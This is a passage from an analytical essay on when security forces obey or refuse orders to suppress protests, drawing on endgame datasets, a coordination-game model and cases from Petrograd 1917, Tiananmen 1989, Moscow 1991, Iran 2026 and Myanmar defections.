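| Socially diverse protest movement | 15 of 34 | 4 of 6 |

Military regimes have the highest rate, as one would expect when soldiers are defending their own government. The claim that a ruler depends on his enforcers means less in such a country, because the rulers and the enforcers are largely the same people.

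Repression is also more common where soldiers share the ruler's background, most obviously when the protesters belong to a different group. In Bahrain, a Sunni royal family used a largely Sunni army, including recruits from abroad, against mainly Shia protesters. Repression is somewhat less common where the ruler keeps forces that rival the regular army, perhaps because the army resents them.

An army that has tortured or killed for a ruler has reason to fear prosecution if he falls, so past abuses should make it more loyal. The data support this less well than they first appear to, because five of the armies with clean records that shifted their loyalty belonged to communist or formerly communist states in Europe. Outside those states, 4 of 9 armies with clean records chose repression, compared with 13 of 24 with a history of abuses. The coding is also debatable. Croissant and colleagues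 coded Serbia's army as having a clean record in 2000, although a UN tribunal later convicted some of its generals over the expulsion of Albanians from Kosovo in 1999.

In *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises* (2023), Tanja Eschenauer-Engler, formerly Eschenauer, examined how such factors combine. She studied 24 endgames from 1986 to 2011, 11 of them repressions and 13 loyalty shifts, using a method for finding conditions, or combinations of them, that always go with a given outcome.

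Army leaders' material privileges, such as high pay, special housing or a free hand in business, mattered most. Leaders had enjoyed extensive privileges in all 11 repressions, and none of the nine armies without them used force. Privileges weren't enough on their own, because four privileged armies also refused. But all seven privileged armies without serious internal divisions used force. These results agree with the team's earlier study of Burma, Sudan and East Germany. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer concluded in *The "dictator's endgame"* that army leaders defend a dictator when their own safety and income depend on his survival.

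Such a perfect fit is easier to get than it looks, because her five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways and she had only 24 cases. She also relied on studies written after the events, and a historian who knows that an army stayed loyal may be quicker to notice its privileges. Money probably matters, but I wouldn't expect the rule to hold without exception in the next 24 uprisings.

Conscription doesn't seem to make soldiers much more reluctant to shoot protesters, though many writers expect it to because it draws soldiers from the same families as the protesters. In Eschenauer-Engler's cases, 7 of 16 conscript armies and 4 of 8 volunteer armies chose repression. Margulies and Johnson (2025), in *Divided loyalty*, studied more than 36,000 days of protest in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015 and found no evidence that conscription made violence by soldiers less likely. They found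 weak evidence of less violence where a larger share of the population served in the military.

All 40 endgames were mainly nonviolent, so testing whether nonviolence encourages defection requires studies that also include violent campaigns. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) found that security forces facing nonviolent campaigns were more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, and that large-scale loyalty shifts were also more likely. Desertion and changing sides were more common in violent campaigns. One possible reason is that a soldier under fire can save his life by running away, while a soldier facing an unarmed crowd can stay and do his job badly.

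Earlier studies may have disagreed about nonviolence because many of them put every form of disloyalty into one category. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues have since published a dataset of disloyalty in *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (2026).

Grewal studied individual enforcers more directly by surveying 2,235 people who said they were serving or former Algerian soldiers. He recruited them through Facebook advertisements during the protests of 2019 and 2020, when Algeria's army abandoned the president and then refrained from shooting protesters. He attributes this restraint largely to the protesters' nonviolence and their friendliness towards the soldiers. But peaceful protesters can still threaten an army's interests, and in an experiment within the survey, reminding respondents that the protesters wanted civilian control of the army made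 them more willing to use repression.

### Uprisings missing from the data

The army defected in 21 of the 40 endgames, or 53 percent. That rate applies only to uprisings that reached an endgame, so it isn't the chance that a ruler who faces protests will lose his enforcers. Uprisings can fail to reach an endgame for several reasons.

Some uprisings never reached the army because obedient police crushed them. Leaving them out makes enforcers look more disobedient than they are. If there were no defections in the 39 campaigns that Croissant and colleagues excluded, the defection rate for all 79 would be 27 percent. The true rate could be higher, because the police didn't crush all 39. Leaving out the uprisings that police crushed also makes obedience look less useful to rulers than it is. Including them would add many cases in which the ruler survived, and so widen the gap in survival between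 rulers whose forces obeyed and those whose forces didn't.

Some rulers never give an order because they expect their men to refuse, and this biases the data the other way. A ruler who resigns or makes concessions before asking the army to shoot isn't counted as a case of defection, even if he did so because he feared one. The data therefore understate how often enforcers restrain rulers, and probably how many rulers they bring down. Benin may be an example. In 1990 its army supported a national conference that set out to strip the president of his powers. Neu treats this as a defection, but Benin isn't among the 40 endgames.

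Expected refusal does appear in the data when the generals expect it. Eschenauer-Engler argues that generals may decline to order a crackdown because they think their troops would disobey and the army would split. Croissant and colleagues would record this as a loyalty shift, although the ordinary soldiers whose expected disobedience caused it never had to refuse an order.

A ruler who doubts some of his units can also send only the ones he trusts. Syria's president used elite units against protesters in 2011, and the case appears in the data as repression. The data don't show how many of the other soldiers would have refused, but any unwillingness among them did little to restrain him, since he got his crackdown anyway.

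Margulies and Johnson looked for signs that rulers avoid giving orders they expect soldiers to refuse. They found that rulers with conscript armies were more likely to deploy soldiers against protesters, whereas rulers who expected conscripts to refuse should have done so less often. This is evidence against the common idea that rulers distrust conscripts. It is much weaker evidence that rulers never hold back for fear of refusal, because most days of protest don't threaten a regime, and soldiers who would guard a street might still refuse to clear it with rifles.

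Protests that never began because people expected the army to shoot are the hardest to count. Since the rulers with the most reliable forces may never face a mass uprising, data that leave them out overstate how far disobedience restrains rulers and understate how well obedience protects them. *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships* offers a theory along these lines of why many dictatorships rarely face mass protest, using a ruler's personal control of his security forces as a sign of their loyalty.

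Nobody knows how many early resignations there have been or how many protests never started, so we can't tell whether the two biases cancel out. *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns* describes the corrections in NAVCO 2.1, but they can't settle this because the dataset still includes only campaigns that happened. The team's 2024 book also uses the same 40 cases, according to *The Dictator's Endgame*, a project page from GIGA, the German research institute where Kuehn works.

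The Arab uprisings of 2011 hint at what the missing protests might have looked like. After Tunisia's president fell, people in neighbouring countries protested, including some who might otherwise have judged it too dangerous. Of the five other Arab armies in the data that year, four repressed the protests and Egypt's staged a coup.

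## Cases of troops ordered against crowds, from Petrograd 1917 to Iran 2026

Counts of how uprisings ended show what each army decided, but not how its units reached that decision, which can take only a few hours. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers who had shot demonstrators on a Sunday killed their commander the next morning. By that evening, more than 66,000 soldiers had joined the revolt.

### Petrograd, February 1917

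Petrograd, then the Russian capital, had a garrison of about 150,000 men. Most belonged to famous guards regiments in name only. *Revolution and Politics in Russia* explains that their units were reserve battalions that trained replacements for the front. General Khabalov, the military commander, had a plan for crushing an uprising, but Trotsky says in *The History of the Russian Revolution* that it really depended on about 10,000 men from the police and the regiments' training squads, which prepared future sergeants. Under the plan, the police would act first, then Cossack cavalry with whips, and the infantry would shoot only if both failed.

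Khabalov followed the plan for three days while strikes and bread protests spread. The tsar ordered him by telegraph to end the disorders the next day. On 26 February (11 March in the Western calendar), the training squads, including the Volynsky regiment's, fired into the crowds and killed about forty people, by the official count.

A mutiny that evening failed. Workers had run to the barracks of the Pavlovsky regiment and told the soldiers that men in their uniform were shooting people. One company marched out to bring its training squad back, exchanged fire with mounted police, and returned to rouse the rest of the regiment. But somebody had hidden most of the weapons. Soldiers of the Preobrazhensky regiment surrounded the mutineers, and nineteen of them went to prison.

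During the night, eighteen men of the Volynsky training company met in a dark corner of their barracks. *The History of the Civil War in the U.S.S.R.*, an official Soviet history, quotes a memoir in which one of the company's soldiers described their plan. Their commander, Lashkevich, had ordered the company to form up at seven. The eighteen assembled it at six instead, which gave them an hour to win over the other men. A sergeant named Kirpichnikov spoke, and the 350 soldiers agreed not to fire on the crowd again. When Lashkevich arrived they shouted him down, and two of them shot at him from a window as he fled.

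After that they couldn't safely go back. Trotsky writes that their only hope was to spread the mutiny, so they went to the neighbouring barracks and called the other soldiers out. The Preobrazhensky regiment, which had put down the Pavlovsky company the evening before, was one of the first to join them. These may not have been the same men, but the regiment's opinion of the tsar can hardly have changed much overnight. It more likely switched sides because there were now more armed mutineers at its gates.

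A military commission of the Duma, the Russian parliament, counted 600 insurgent soldiers on the afternoon of the 26th, 10,200 the next morning, 25,700 by midday and 66,700 by evening. Two days later there were about 170,000, more than the original garrison. Khabalov sent a thousand men against the mutineers under a colonel he considered brave and resolute, but he later told investigators that this had produced no results.

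Trotsky claims that the tsar's garrison had ceased to exist by the night of the 27th, but more than half of it had not yet joined the revolt, according to the commission's figures. By the next morning, though, Khabalov could find only 600 infantry and 500 cavalry who would still obey him. Tens of thousands of soldiers had evidently done nothing for either side, which was enough to leave the tsar without an army in his capital. The troops he sent from the front began to fraternise with rebel soldiers before they reached the city. His front commanders advised him to give way, and he abdicated.

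### Why each unit waits for the others

The sociologist Jean-Baptiste Gallopin calls such mutinies coordination games in *If a Dictator Rises, Protest, Even Armed Resistance, Won't Work* (first published in Aeon, 2019). In a coordination game, people want to do what the others do, even if they would have preferred something else, because working against each other is the worst outcome for everybody. A loyal officer may therefore join a mutiny to avoid fighting his comrades, while a discontented one may stay at his post because he expects the mutiny to fail.

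A small model makes the reasoning clearer. Suppose an officer thinks there is a probability p that the other units will refuse to fire. If they refuse and he fires, he pays a cost L for fighting his comrades and ending up on the losing side. If they fire and he refuses, he pays P, the punishment. If everybody fires, he pays K, which is how much he minds killing these people. Refusing together costs him nothing. He does better to refuse when

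p > (P − K) / (P − K + L).

With P = 10, K = 2 and L = 8, he should refuse if he thinks the others are more likely than not to refuse. If K rises to 6, a one-in-three chance that they will refuse is enough. If K is greater than P, he refuses whatever he expects the others to do. It makes sense for anyone less scrupulous to do what everybody else does, so the same army could either fire or refuse.

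Trotsky described the same calculation among the soldiers. He thought they turned once they believed the people might win, because then they wouldn't have to return to barracks and answer for what they had done. He also described how an officer could prevent this by pointing his revolver, as the line wavered, at the soldier the others were watching. If the officer killed that man, the rest fired, but they might not if someone in the crowd shot the officer first.

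Gallopin's main case is Tunisia on 14 January 2011. He reconstructed the day from press accounts, interviews and a leaked 1,200-page judicial investigation, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *When Militaries Turn Against Authoritarians* (2025). A mutiny began in an elite police unit guarding the interior ministry against the largest demonstration so far. The unit's leader brought in two more units by pretending to act on orders. When their officers realised he had lied, they stayed with him because the alternative was to shoot at him. Within minutes, President Ben Ali's head of security, who was still loyal, persuaded the president to board a plane to avoid a bloodbath.

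Gallopin concludes that expectations decide the outcome on such days much more than long-standing grievances do. The Tunisian case supports him, because a lie can change officers' expectations within an hour but can't give them a grievance. Grievances still matter in the model, as does pay, because both affect what a man stands to lose and therefore how much encouragement he needs before he refuses. Petrograd's reservists were waiting to be sent to a losing war. News of the Volynsky mutiny might have spread more slowly among well-paid volunteers.

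He goes too far when he writes that mutinies "reliably occur" once only large-scale killing can save the government. Sudan fits his claim, since soldiers there wavered in April 2019 only after scattered protests had grown into a huge sit-in outside army headquarters. But armies used force in 19 of the 40 endgames that Croissant and colleagues studied, and one of the best-known massacres of protesters took place after a general had refused his orders.

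### Beijing, 1989

On 18 May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian left the hospital where he was recovering from a kidney stone to receive orders at the Beijing Military Region's headquarters. He commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles from the capital. Students had occupied Tiananmen Square for weeks to demand political reform. Xu's superiors told him to bring 15,000 men into Beijing by 20 May, with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition.

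Historians knew that General Xu Qinxian had refused to attack Tiananmen Square, but the details were unclear until 25 November 2025, when a six-hour video of his court martial appeared online, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990. Three historians of the protests who examined the footage told The New York Times, in *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025), that they believed it was authentic or saw no reason to doubt it.

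Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives Xu's account in English. He asked what the order meant by "other weapons" and learned that it meant heavy machine guns. He then said that this was a mass political movement, and that the government should settle it by political means or, if it had to use the army, keep the troops on the outskirts. He said that soldiers and ordinary people would be mixed together, without the clear lines of a war. He suggested that the country's leading political bodies discuss the order before anyone carried it out. Another general at the meeting testified that nobody spoke for about a minute.

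Xu's superiors insisted that he at least pass the order on. He relayed it by telephone to his army's political commissar and added that he couldn't command the operation himself. At his trial he said that the unit should carry out the order but that he personally was unwilling to take part. The next day one of his officers begged him to stay with the army if it went into Beijing, and he agreed. By then it was too late, and the leadership cut off his contact with his officers.

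Xu's defence lawyer argued that this was "passive non-execution", which was less serious than obstructing the troops or inciting them to rebel. Xu had good reason to play down his defiance in court, but his conduct in May fits the description. It resembles that of the German policemen at Józefów, whose private scruples left their units free to go on killing. The court sentenced him to five years in prison. Under a new commander, the 38th Army became notorious for its advance into Beijing on 3 and 4 June, when it shot bystanders as well as people who resisted. Across the city, soldiers killed hundreds of people, and by some estimates thousands.

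Other soldiers shared Xu's reluctance. Gallopin writes that troops fraternised with the demonstrators and that some officers publicly condemned martial law. The first attempt to move the army into the city failed amid confusion, shirking and insubordination, according to the Guggenheim Foundation's account of his research. But no officer tried to lead an open mutiny that others could join. The government withdrew these troops, indoctrinated others from remote regions, and sent those in with a clear order to crush the protest.

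Distance can't be the whole explanation, since the 38th Army was based nearby. Secrecy probably mattered too. The historian Wu Renhua points out that commanders delivered the orders orally and perhaps summoned the generals one at a time, so that they couldn't share their doubts. At Xu's trial the prosecutor treated publicity as part of the harm, reading out foreign news reports of the refusal and leaflets from the square that called Xu a hero of democracy. So the protesters knew about him, but the other generals would have needed to know that somebody was ready to act with them.

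### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials announced a state of emergency and tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev from power. They included the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, resisted them from the parliament building, known as the White House, while crowds gathered outside. The plotters had tanks in the city and the KGB's elite anti-terrorist unit, the Alpha Group, but never stormed the building.

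Several people later claimed credit for this. In the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men*, Yeltsin said that the KGB called in about twenty Alpha commanders one by one and threatened them with court martial and execution, but all of them refused. The KGB then assembled them in a gym, where they refused again. By his account, the assault was delayed four times, from six in the evening on 20 August to three the next morning.

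Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, gave a different account. According to The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011), he said that he and his deputies refused an order to arrest Yeltsin on the evening of the 19th. He then telephoned the head of Alpha, who agreed not to act either. A third version, in TIME's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup*, credits General Alexander Lebed, whose tanks stood outside the White House. Lebed had the tanks turn their turrets away from the building, and their crews had no ammunition.

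These stories come from the winning side, and some conflict with other evidence. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), a study published by the American military, notes that Grachev had helped to plan the emergency before it began. At midday on the 20th he attended a meeting to plan the attack on the White House. He testified that he thought the attack was a dubious idea but "kept my opinion to myself", and another general there said that nobody refused. This testimony is hard to reconcile with open defiance the evening before.

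The study concludes that the military didn't mutiny and that only a few troops went over to Yeltsin. Commanders were willing to move their forces into Moscow but not to use them against the White House's defenders. Some, including Grachev and the air force chief, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, privately promised Yeltsin that they would disobey an order to attack. That night Yazov heard how large the crowd was and, fearing heavy bloodshed and perhaps civil war, took Shaposhnikov's advice to halt. If this account is right, the army brought down the coup without anyone having to refuse a final order to attack.

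The plotters made their own position worse by refusing to put orders in writing, because officers suspected that politicians would blame the army for any deaths. One general said that when he had sent troops against civilians in earlier years, he had received his orders only by telephone, and Gorbachev had afterwards acted as if he knew nothing about it. In the model, an officer who might be prosecuted for obeying has a high K even if obeying wouldn't trouble his conscience.

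Yeltsin's side also tried to shape what officers expected. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studies coups, argues that the plotters had far more power than Yeltsin's supporters, who compensated with a misinformation campaign, according to War on the Rocks. Yeltsin's supporters kept announcing that military units had joined them, when very few had. Officers couldn't easily check, and a general who believed the announcements had good reason to hold his own men back.

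### Iran, January 2026

Iran's government killed more protesters in two days than any of the governments described above. The protests began on 28 December 2025, after the currency lost 84 percent of its value against the dollar. On 6 January Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, called on Iranians to go out at 8 p.m. on the 8th and 9th. People did so in all 31 provinces, including many who had never protested before.

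Two former members of the Revolutionary Guards and others who knew of the government's plan for protests told The Wall Street Journal that it had four stages. The first three allowed increasingly harsh policing, which could include firing pellets and calling in the Basij, a plainclothes militia under the Guards' command. The fourth, for protests that amounted to a warlike threat, blocked communications, allowed military weapons and put the Guards in charge. Iran's leaders had avoided using the fourth stage on a wide scale until Pahlavi's call and new threats of American and Israeli strikes.

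In Iran, armed men were waiting on rooftops and bridges and in the main squares by the morning of 8 January 2026. Witnesses in some larger cities saw pickup trucks carrying .50-calibre machine guns. The Revolutionary Guards' intelligence branch sent text messages warning parents that their children could die if they joined the protests, and called taking part treason.

Ordinary policing failed that evening. Near the interior ministry in Tehran, policemen fired plastic pellets, but the crowd kept coming. In the small town of Zarrinshahr, protesters entered the governor's headquarters. Then mobile phones stopped working across the country, and soon afterwards shooting began in many places at about the same time. The timing points to a central order rather than frightened men firing on their own initiative. Snipers shot into the crowds. Gunmen on motorcycles executed some of the people left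 behind, and the security forces later hunted down and tortured others.

A man who sent recordings from Kermanshah, in western Iran, told Human Rights Watch that every street he tried was blocked and that the security forces were shooting (*Iran*, 2026). The organisation counted at least 400 bodies in videos from one site where families had come to identify the dead. It called this an undercount because the bodies lay on top of one another.

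The death toll is disputed. The government says about 3,000 people died and blames the United States and Israel. Human rights organisations have documented at least 7,000 deaths, according to the Journal. TIME reports that Iranian health officials spoke of 30,000 killed in 48 hours. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad and hostile to the government, puts the toll for 8 and 9 January above 36,500, citing classified documents and accounts from medical staff and families.

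The figure of 7,000 is best read as a minimum. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported earlier that the internet shutdown made it hard to judge the true scale, and that many families had reason to bury their dead quietly. The two highest figures could be right, but outsiders can't check the documents or the officials' calculations. In *Iran's Massacres Will Haunt the Regime*, Habibpour and Grewal (2026) put the toll at thousands and potentially tens of thousands. Even the government's number would make this one of the deadliest crackdowns on street protest in decades.

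Enough men in Iran obeyed to shoot thousands of people in two days. The death toll doesn't measure how many others refused, fired high or stayed at home. Anyone who did had strong reasons to hide it, and the shutdown made it harder for others to find out. Any refusals were too few or too scattered to stop the killing, and the government survived.

Many protesters had expected the Islamic Republic to fall. A delivery driver in Tehran told the Journal he was sure it was about to collapse. A 17-year-old porter who was wounded that night told DW he had expected an American attack to finish it. Such confidence helps a crowd only if the troops facing it also expect the regime to fall. The threat of foreign attack may have made the Guards more willing to shoot, because it let their commanders present the crowd as part of a war.

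### Pivotal units, time and communications

A unit can be pivotal because nobody else can do its job or because other units follow its example. Alpha was pivotal in Moscow because the plotters had few other men trained to storm a building. The Volynsky company mattered for its example. It was one of the training squads Khabalov had relied on, and it had fired on the crowd only the day before, so other soldiers could infer much more from its mutiny than from one by an unruly regiment. The Tunisian mutiny also began in an elite unit. A ruler who depends on a few trusted units has fewer men to worry about, but he loses more when one of those units refuses.

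Having a separate, ideological force isn't always enough to protect a ruler. Alpha belonged to the KGB, not the army, but the plotters in Moscow still couldn't use it. Its men took their orders from a committee that had seized power the day before and wouldn't sign the orders. Iran's Guards had much more at stake, because they were the strongest political and military force in the state they were defending and could expect to lose everything if it fell.

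Delay can help a ruler replace unwilling troops, or help the troops see that others are holding back too. The Chinese government had sixteen days between Xu's refusal and the massacre, long enough to replace him and prepare other troops. Khabalov had a few hours, and the troops he needed as replacements were at the front. In Moscow, if Yeltsin's account is right, each postponement gave the officers more time to notice that nobody else was attacking. Pahlavi's announcement gave Iran's government two days to get its men into position. Because the shooting then began almost everywhere at once, few units could have waited to see what others would do.

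The Guggenheim Foundation concludes that armies seldom abandon a ruler unless the protests are peaceful as well as large and persistent. Petrograd doesn't fit this well, because its workers killed policemen and burned down the barracks of a battalion that held out, although they were careful to treat most soldiers as friends. In Iran, protesters in Isfahan threw petrol bombs at the state broadcaster and beat up members of the Basij. Whether a crowd attacks the men it needs to disobey orders may matter more than whether it is violent. But we can't know whether the Guards would have held their fire against a gentler crowd.

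Other men can also follow a refusal only if they hear about it. The Volynsky mutineers only had to walk to the next barracks to spread the word. In Tunis and Moscow, officers could contact each other directly. China's leaders isolated Xu from his own army within days. Iran's security forces presumably still had radios when the government cut the telephones, but radio messages went through headquarters, and a commander whose men had refused would have had little reason to announce it.

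## Whether soldiers refused from conscience or self-interest

Many of the soldiers who mutinied in Petrograd hated shooting at hungry workers, but the army was also about to send them to the front, and bringing down the tsar offered a way out of both. We often can't tell which motive mattered more to a particular man.

### Telling the motives apart

The soldiers' demands are the obvious evidence of their motives, since sailors who want higher pay usually ask for it. But demands can mislead, because a soldier who disobeys out of expectation that the president will lose may say he refuses to kill his countrymen, which is a more honourable reason.

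A soldier can misrepresent his motives more easily than the danger he faced. If he won't attack a machine gun, he may simply want to live. If his targets are unarmed and the ruler looks secure, obeying is safer than refusing, so fear is a poor explanation for his refusal. The punishment he risks is also evidence of his motive. A man who risks prison to avoid joining a massacre that would have put him in no danger probably objects to the massacre.

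A soldier's motives are also easier to judge if we know who the targets were and how he treated other civilians before and after. If an army burned a minority's villages last year and refuses to fire on a crowd in the capital this year, its soldiers may care about the people in that crowd without objecting to killing civilians in general.

These tests work worst when the refusal succeeds, because the ruler falls, nobody punishes the men who disobeyed him, and we never learn what they would have been willing to suffer.

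### Mutinies over pay, food and survival

The table applies the tests to five mutinies. Nobody had ordered these men to harm civilians, so the mutinies can't show how many of them would have refused.

| Mutiny | Main demands | Danger of obeying | Enemy | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spithead, 1797 | Better pay and food, care for the sick | Ordinary naval service | French fleet | None, after a royal pardon |
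| The Nore, 1797 | More regular pay, a say over officers | Ordinary naval service | French and Dutch fleets | More than twenty hangings |
| French army, 1917 | Leave, better food, no more hopeless attacks | Very high | German army | About 550 death sentences, most of them commuted |
| German fleet, 1918 | No last battle, then freedom for arrested comrades | Very high | British fleet | Hundreds of arrests |
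| Invergordon, 1931 | No pay cuts | Low | None (peacetime exercises) | Discharge for about 200 men |

The sailors at Spithead, an anchorage near Portsmouth, hadn't had a pay rise since the 1650s, and ships' pursers gave them fourteen ounces of food for every pound. They promised to sail at once if the French fleet came out. Parliament raised their pay within weeks. Crews at the Nore, in the Thames estuary, then made wider demands and blockaded London, but the government cut off their supplies until the mutiny collapsed. That October, several ships that had mutinied at the Nore helped defeat the Dutch fleet at Camperdown.

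The French mutinies followed a disastrous offensive in April 1917 and affected around half the army's divisions. Most of the mutineers kept holding their trenches but refused to attack. They were thinking of others as well as themselves, because a rumour that colonial troops were shooting striking women in Paris had enraged men with families at home. General Philippe Pétain, the new commander, suspended large offensives, granted more leave and improved the food, and the army stayed in the war.

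Many of the German sailors who mutinied in late October 1918 were at first trying to survive a war that was nearly over. Their admirals had planned a last battle with the British although the government was already seeking an armistice. The navy called off the battle and took some of the arrested men to Kiel, where their comrades demanded their release. A patrol shot at the demonstrators and killed several. By 4 November the mutineers controlled the city, and by the 9th the revolution they had started had forced the emperor from his throne.

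Self-interest may spread through a force more easily than conscience. A pay cut affects everyone on the same day, and each sailor can more easily guess what his shipmates think of it than whether they would object to shooting a prisoner.

### Refusing to harm civilians

On 16 March 1968 an American infantry company killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam (347 by the US Army's count, 504 by the Vietnamese government's). Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw soldiers closing in on villagers hiding in a bunker and landed his helicopter between the two groups. He told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if the soldiers shot at the villagers, and persuaded other pilots to fly about ten people out. His crew also pulled a living child from a ditch full of bodies. Thompson then reported the killing, and commanders ordered the company to stop.

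The case that Thompson acted from conscience is about as strong as it could be. He had no tie to the villagers and could have flown on in safety. Intervening risked a gunfight with his own side, and afterward he faced death threats and a powerful congressman's attempt to have him prosecuted. He wasn't opposed to killing in war, since his job that morning was to draw enemy fire so that gunships could attack. He also had advantages that few enforcers have, because he belonged to a different unit and had a radio and two armed men who backed him. Several soldiers on the ground refused to shoot, but they mostly stood aside while others went on shooting.

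The motives of whole armies are harder to establish. In *Staying Quartered*, Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham (2014) compared seven armies that disobeyed orders to put down mass protests between 2000 and 2011 (those of Serbia, Argentina, Georgia, Ukraine, Ecuador, Tunisia and Egypt) with three that obeyed (those of Bolivia, Iran and Bahrain). All seven disobedient armies thought that putting down protests wasn't a proper job for soldiers, and six felt responsible to the people more than to the government. But five of the seven were also unhappy with their pay, equipment or living conditions, and the other two were partly so. In four cases the order had no legal basis, and in three the army was divided. None of these conditions applied to the armies that obeyed.

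A comparison like this can't show which motive mattered, because conscience and grievance nearly always occurred together. Pion-Berlin and colleagues suggest that they may have reinforced each other. Their idea of professional identity also differs somewhat from conscience, since a general may think that dispersing crowds is beneath his soldiers without thinking it wrong to shoot anyone. Argentina's army had been damaged by its part in the dictatorship's killings of the 1970s and 1980s, and a law now barred it from internal security work. The army is also the only one of the seven that Pion-Berlin and colleagues didn't classify as siding with the people.

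Some of these armies were violent towards other civilians, which makes it less likely that they refused from conscience. Serbia's army refused to shoot Serbs in 2000, a year after it had helped to expel Albanians from Kosovo. It was also annoyed that the police had received large pay rises. Egypt's high command promised in 2011 not to use force against the Egyptian people, but in October of that year army vehicles ran over Christian demonstrators in Cairo.

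Georgia, Egypt and Ecuador had laws that let the president use the army, but their armies disobeyed anyway. Pion-Berlin and colleagues offer two explanations: either the officers felt strongly enough to risk punishment, or they were betting that the president would fall and his successor would be grateful. All seven presidents whose armies disobeyed did fall, so officers who made that bet would have been right. In Bolivia, where the army obeyed, at least one soldier was shot for refusing orders. His refusal is better evidence of conviction than that of any of the seven armies.

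### Defectors in Myanmar

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021 and shot people who protested. More than 3,000 soldiers then left and joined the resistance, according to *Soldiers in Myanmar defect after the coup*, a summary from the Danish Institute for International Studies. They were less than 1 percent of the army if it had 350,000 to 400,000 members, the figure given by The Conversation. But a researcher at the US Institute of Peace later estimated that it had only about 150,000, as reported in Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar military strength likely half of current estimates*, which would make the defectors about 2 percent. The Lowy Institute's *Myanmar's military numbers* cautions that no one really knows the army's size.

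Myanmar's police defected at a much higher rate than its soldiers. New Mandala's *Defection and revolution in Myanmar* reported in 2024 that about 4,000 soldiers and 10,000 police officers had defected. The country had some 80,000 police, so about one in eight had left. The government had relied heavily on the police to confront the protesters. Most police officers live among civilians, while soldiers and their families are often isolated on bases.

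In the memoirs DIIS published, defectors describe disgust and shame at an army that was "killing its own people". Ah Lynn and Kyed likewise found in *Defecting soldiers are a significant symbolic blow to Myanmar´s military rule* that violence against civilians was a key motive in the first months. They also found deep resentment of a corrupt army that exploited its own men.

That resentment is prominent in People's Goal's *Defecting to Myanmar's Spring Revolution* (2024), which draws on about 54 online discussions organised by a group founded by defected officers. One man recalled getting about two eggs a day. Another had joined after police arrested him and made him choose between the army and jail. A former sergeant said most soldiers thought only about food and a place to sleep, and would leave at once if they had other work. He also thought they would kill anyone they were told to kill,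 so their unhappiness with the army didn't make civilians any safer.

The early defectors had little selfish reason to leave. The resistance was weak in 2021 and had little to offer them, the army threatened them with death, and they were putting their families in danger. The motives of later defectors are harder to judge. From April 2022 the opposition's National Unity Government paid cash rewards to soldiers who brought military equipment with them, and from 2023 more of the defectors came from the front line. Kyed writes in New Mandala that people have seen these later defectors as driven more by exhaustion and fear of dying in battle.

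Soldiers' stated motives are also somewhat unreliable, because the opposition registers a soldier as a defector and pays him a monthly allowance only if he denounces military dictatorship. A soldier who left because he was hungry therefore has a reason to say he left over politics.

The choice of victims seems to have mattered too. In 2017 the same army killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh, but no comparable wave of defections followed. In 2021 it was shooting people from the Bamar Buddhist majority, to which most soldiers belong. But in 2017 there was also no movement ready to take defectors in, so the difference doesn't prove that soldiers cared only about their own group. Ah Lynn and Kyed found in *Soldier Defections in Myanmar* that soldiers revolted by the violence usually needed such support before they defected. Two captains who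 had fled early on provided some of it through Facebook, telling other soldiers that leaving was honourable and helping them find a way out.

None of this has stopped the army's rulers, who began enforcing conscription in 2024. The army took in about 60,000 recruits in 2025, compared with an average of about 10,000 a year from 2017, according to Radio Free Asia's Burmese service (2026). The 2025 intake was about fifteen times the 4,000 soldiers who had defected by 2024. Burma News International's *Conscripts Make Up Over 70 Percent of Myanmar Junta's Frontline Troops* (2026) reports that 109 of the 152 troops on one battalion's July 2026 deployment roster, obtained through a defector, were conscripts.

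Kyed thought in 2024 that conscription might backfire because unwilling recruits would flee when they could. Some have fled, including four young men who told the BBC they had escaped to the rebels. But according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026), rebel commanders told the BBC that conscription had let the army replace its losses while their own forces ran short of men and weapons. The conscripts are hardly more devoted to the regime than the men they replaced, and they fight because someone caught them in the street and sent them to the front.

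### What soldiers say they would do

In June 2025 researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 serving members of the US armed forces about unlawful orders. The university announced that 80 percent understood their duty to the constitution and humanitarian law even when given orders that violated them (UMass Amherst, 2025). The 80 percent seems to include everyone except the 9 percent who would "obey any order", the 9 percent who didn't know and the 2 percent who had no comment.

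Far fewer said they would refuse a particular order. Between a third and a half would disobey if told to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city, according to Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025), written by two of the researchers. The answers also depended on what came before the question. When the researchers asked about the nuclear bomb first, 69 percent said they would obey, compared with 56 percent when they first asked people to think about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. Reminding people that shooting civilians violates international law raised the share willing to disobey by 8 percentage points.

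If a few questions on a form can sway 13 people in a hundred, a shouting officer or a frightened platoon could surely sway more, in either direction. Real orders are also rarely labelled as unlawful. A court martial can convict a soldier for obeying an unlawful order or for disobeying a lawful one, and he may not learn whether the order was lawful until the trial. In November 2025, when six members of Congress told troops that they must refuse illegal orders, President Trump called this seditious behaviour "punishable by death". Charli Carpenter, who directs the survey, has called whether troops would actually disobey "a murkier question" (UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*).

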